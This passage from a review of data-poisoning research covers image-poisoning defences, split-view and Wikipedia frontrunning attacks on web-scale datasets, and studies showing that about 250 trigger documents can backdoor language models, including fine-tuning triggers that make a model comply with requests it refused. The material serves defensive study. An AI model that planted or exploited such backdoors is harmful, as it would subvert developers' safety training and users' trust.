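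The nearest-neighbour filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images when tested against feature collision, and all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images when tested against Convex Polytope. No attack succeeded afterwards, and the filtered networks kept their accuracy. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision ones. The nearest-neighbour filter did worse when the target's class was less than about 70% as large as the others, because there were too few real neighbours to outvote the poisons. Duplicating the images in the small class solved this problem.

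Aghakhani and colleagues then tested the filter against Bullseye Polytope. With five poisons and k = 1, the filter reduced Convex Polytope's success rate from 37.25% to 6.75%, but Bullseye Polytope's only from 42.5% to 20.5%. At k = 10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell to zero, and the filter removed about 26 of the 500 fine-tuning images, including all five poisons. With ten poisons, the attack's success rate was still 31.25% at k = 8 but fell to 0.25% at k = 22. All these values of k are below the recommended minimum, which would be 50 here, so Bullseye Polytope did not defeat the filter as Peri and colleagues meant it to be used.

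Aghakhani and colleagues identify two situations in which the defence could fail. The poisons may outnumber the real images in the target's class, or the target may belong to no class in the training set, as with an object that someone wants to smuggle past a scanner. In the second case, there is no single class of neighbours to outvote the poisons.

Witches' Brew matches gradients across all the layers of a network and does not need to place poisons near the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that its poisons were spread out like clean images of the same class, so filters based on feature space did little better than guessing.

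Later filters detect poisons by other signs. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, introduced EPIC, which repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training. In their test on TinyImageNet, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 0%. But when Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) retested it on TinyImageNet in *SAGE*, EPIC left the success rate unchanged at 30% while discarding about 40% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, when the victim model was trained from scratch, it also discarded about 40% of the images but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons on average.

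SAGE, their own method, starts from a few images that an expert has checked, by default two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. It uses a network trained on a separate dataset to compare every other training image with these, and removes any that resemble the poisons more than the clean examples. On CIFAR-10, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons for each of three attacks (feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching), and removed no more than 2% of the training set. The attacks' success rates fell to between 0% and 5%.

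The success rates should be interpreted with caution. Without a defence, gradient matching at a bound of 8 succeeded in 75% of trials, and the victims were 94.9% accurate. With the nearest-neighbour filter, it succeeded in 10% of trials, and accuracy fell to 89.7%. But the filter removed only about 205 images, 19 of them poisons. Removing 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy by five points, and removing 19 of 500 poisons should not stop an attack that Geiping and colleagues had seen survive the loss of half the training data. Something else about how the defended networks were trained probably differed. The number of poisons SAGE found is therefore better evidence for SAGE than the drop in the attack's success rate.

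SAGE also needs the defender to find two poisons first, and a targeted attack gives no obvious reason to look for them. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, an expert would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) introduces a statistical test for poisoning, the "conformal separability test", and reports that the test detected Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 in an experiment with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models.

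### Making training resistant

A defender can also leave the poisons in and change how the network learns. Peri and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to increase its error. It stopped 98.6% of otherwise successful Convex Polytope attacks but lowered accuracy from about 94% to 85%. Geiping and colleagues later adapted the technique specifically to poisoning in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) and reported that their version worked against a range of attacks.

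Differentially private training caps each example's gradient and adds random noise, which limits how far any one example can move the weights. This should weaken poisons, but it also weakens the influence of clean examples. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, reducing the success rate of Witches' Brew to below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

A less demanding option is to clean the pictures before training. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) added random noise to every training image and used a ready-made image-generating model to remove it, which also disrupts the attacker's small changes. In white-box transfer learning, light noise cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the victim model was trained from scratch, 2% to 16%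 of attacks still succeeded. Ten times as much noise lowered accuracy in the transfer test to about 87%.

### Guarantees against future attacks

An attacker who knows which defence is in use may find a way round it. Han and colleagues suggest that more varied poisons could evade SAGE, but leave testing this to future work. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

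Hong and colleagues obtain such a proof by training many networks on differently noised copies of the data and taking a vote, but the proof covers only very small changes to the data. They cite a certified radius of 0.1, the total distance by which all the training images together may move. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single CIFAR-10 poison at the benchmark's bound can move by as much as 1.7. The certificate therefore does not guarantee the low success rates they measured.

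Partition aggregation divides the training set into parts, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on each poisoned item affecting only one part. One poison can then change at most one vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If 60 networks vote "fish" and 40 vote "dog", nine poisons cannot change the result. Withstanding the benchmark's 500 poisons would require a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 of CIFAR-10's images. Networks trained on so little data would rarely agree by such a margin.

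Using fewer, more robust networks may help. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reports that when the individual networks are robust, splitting the training data into a few parts gives stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. Its exact certificates apply only to sufficiently wide networks and cover changes to labels. The 2026 work on graphs covers changes to labels and to the links between items. Neither guarantee applies to a correctly labelled photograph with slightly altered pixels.

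## Scraped training data and the supply chain of deployed and frontier models

All the attacks and defences described so far start with the poisons already in the training set. The papers Huang co-wrote suggested some ways they could get there. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave poisoned images online and wait for a bot to scrape them into a dataset. The retailer in their spam-filter example could add to the filter's training data just by emailing people inside an organisation. They ended the paper hoping it would draw attention to "data reliability and provenance", provenance being the record of where data came from and who has changed it since.

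MetaPoison recommends that no single source dominate a training set or any one class in it. This should make the attacks harder, because their poisons usually come from one class and may have to make up a large part of it, which is difficult to arrange when the images come from many independent websites. But in every experiment the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves, and none of them checked whether a scraper would have collected the images.

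### How web data reaches a training set

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that a vast literature presumes an attacker can modify the training data, and they ask whether anyone actually could.

Many image datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of links and captions, and users download the images from the original websites. Those images can change after the list is published. When a domain registration lapses, whoever buys the domain decides what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different data.

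LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of them, about 40,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for no more than $60 a year. Even new datasets are vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloads such datasets from the original links, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. In six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

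Witches' Brew poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet, or about 640 images. The LAION attacker would control 0.01% of the dataset, which is a fifth of that share but over 60 times as many images. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, while models trained on LAION learn to match images with free-form captions, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned images can be applied from one to the other.

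Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. A model trained on this copy gave a particular picture the label they wanted in 60% of cases. In a second version, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a particular picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

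The first version has the same aim as the attacks in Huang's papers. The attacker can't change the labels here either, because the captions are part of the published list. But nobody compares hundreds of millions of images with their captions, so she can skip the hardest part of clean-label poisoning, which is making an altered image still look like what its label describes. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that attacks on uncurated data don't have to be stealthy.

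Datasets built from periodic snapshots of a website have a different weakness, which is that an attacker can time a malicious edit to be live when the snapshot is taken. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but its snapshots follow a predictable schedule, and a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Using only past edit records, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they add that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

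### Hashes, delays and their limits

The proposed remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its link, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Hashes only help if downloaders check them, and nearly all the download scripts for two older face datasets ignored the hashes provided.

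Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, more than 60% of what was left, even though most had probably changed because a website resized or re-encoded them. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design images that fool it.

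A more important gap for Huang's attacks is that a hash proves only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it. In the Poison Frogs scenario, the attacker alters the image before the scraper finds it, so the poisoned image gets a valid hash.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot so that it can include trusted editors' corrections. They estimate that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Both remedies depend on editors recognising malicious edits, and the team warns that they may miss a change that looks valid to people and affects only what a machine learns. Clean-label poisons are changes of this kind, so disguising a poison could help an attacker wherever people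 review the data.

General web crawls have no trusted original and no editor. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which resembles MetaPoison's advice about sources. This rule would presumably also exclude many legitimate images that appear only once.

### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

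Language models learn from web text on a similar scale. Earlier poisoning studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would soon need to control an implausible number of documents, and larger models would be safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlini was one of its senior advisers. It trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which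 gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The team also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. It ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

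"Near-constant" is a fair description, but 250 documents did not affect all the models equally. In Anthropic's published plots, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. With 500 documents, most of the difference disappeared.

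The pattern also held for a trigger that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

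It is much less clear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive until a company releases the model. Souly and colleagues did not assess this for realistic safety training. They report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, but those tests used smaller models and only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Earlier findings are mixed. In one study they cite, backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived, but those that make it give harmful answers mostly did not. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models. More training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

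Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the pattern continues in models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code. It regards poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisons. This argument is persuasive for documents that turn into gibberish, which a filter should be able to find. It is less persuasive for the poisons in *Winter Soldier*, which contain neither the secret prompt nor the response. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that data filtering alone may not rule out such backdoors.

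Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main problem has always been getting any data she controls into the training set, not the number of documents. Carlini and colleagues had shown that this can be cheap when the training set is a published list of image links. Getting text past a particular developer's selection and filtering may be much harder.

Huang's attacks solve a different problem, so these results shouldn't be read as an improvement on them. The language-model attacks are backdoors that need a trigger in the input, while Huang's need none. A 3% change to a pixel can go unnoticed, but a word can't be changed so slightly, and the poisoned documents in this study look odd to any reader. "Clean-label" also has no obvious meaning in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token and there are no separate labels to keep correct.

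The near-constant number of poisons also does not carry over to images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the Convex Polytope attack, using a hundred times as many poisons did not make up for a hundred times as much data.

### What official guidance takes from this research

Two official documents from 2025 discuss poisoned data at length. AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), catalogues attacks on machine learning and possible defences. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) gives practical advice to organisations that use AI. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

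Huang's papers are cited in the research literature and in NIST's catalogue, but rarely in work on language models or in practical advice.

| Document | Which of Huang's attack papers it cites | What it cites them for |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Poison Frogs, MetaPoison, Witches' Brew | Examples of research that presumes access to the training data |
| Souly and colleagues | None | Not applicable |
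| NIST | Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope, MetaPoison, Witches' Brew | Techniques for targeted clean-label poisoning |
| NSA | None named in the main text | Not applicable |

Souly and colleagues rely on Carlini and colleagues for the claim that attackers can manipulate web data. The "Huang" they cite is Hai Huang, a different researcher. Their reference to *Winter Soldier* connects their work to the image attacks indirectly at most.

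NIST calls Witches' Brew a state-of-the-art targeted attack and describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against". It notes that researchers had tested nearly all of these attacks only on images. Its suggested protections include access controls, data cleaning, and records of where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. Shafahi and colleagues had asked for such records in 2018, but NIST cites a different work for them, so the agreement is not evidence that they influenced NIST.

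In its chapter on generative AI, NIST cites Carlini and colleagues on the danger of lapsed domains and recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that downloaders check them. The chapter also uses "targeted poisoning" more loosely than the image papers do, including cases in which a trigger word makes a model produce bad summaries. Those would be backdoor attacks under the image papers' definitions.

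The NSA and its partners follow Carlini and colleagues closely and quote one sentence word for word. They repeat the $60 price and the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia, but omit the warning that bans and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker below that estimate. Besides hashes, they recommend that curators periodically download the data again to look for changes, and that organisations keep a signed record that users can add to but not alter. They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now.

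Two other pieces of advice are poorly suited to targeted poisoning. The agencies suggest using the speed of change to distinguish an attack from ordinary data drift, since an attack is more likely to cause abrupt and dramatic changes. A model that misclassifies one chosen photograph shows no such change. They also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisons until the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger models. Adding clean data may still help if it comes after the poisons, since further clean training weakened one of their backdoors.

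### Known incidents and tampered models

Documented cases of poisoning look quite different from the laboratory attacks. NIST lists examples involving three systems:

- Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down after less than a day of interaction with users.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.
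- Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing and analysing malware, which led to its misclassification.

All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers didn't have to predict what a future scraper would collect. The VirusTotal case comes closest to the clean-label setting. NIST gives malware as an example of that setting because attackers can submit files to services like VirusTotal, while antivirus software or another outside process labels them. But NIST does not suggest that the attackers optimised their files against a surrogate model.

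Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions, whose new owner used it to show advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. This is evidence against split-view poisoning up to 2022, the date of their last copy of LAION-400M. It is weaker evidence against poisoned pictures that an attacker posted before the scraper collected them, because those pictures would not have changed, and a victim might never notice one wrong answer.

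An attacker can also tamper with the model itself instead of the training data, which NIST classifies separately as model poisoning. Poison Frogs relies on the victim downloading an untampered network that the attacker can download too. In model poisoning, the attacker supplies a network whose weights already contain a backdoor. NIST cites research in which such backdoors survived the user's own fine-tuning or additional safety training.

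Checking the hashes of training images does not prevent this, and a hash of the model file only confirms that the file is the one its supplier published. The NSA and its partners therefore advise buyers to ask developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage if an attacker controls a model's output.
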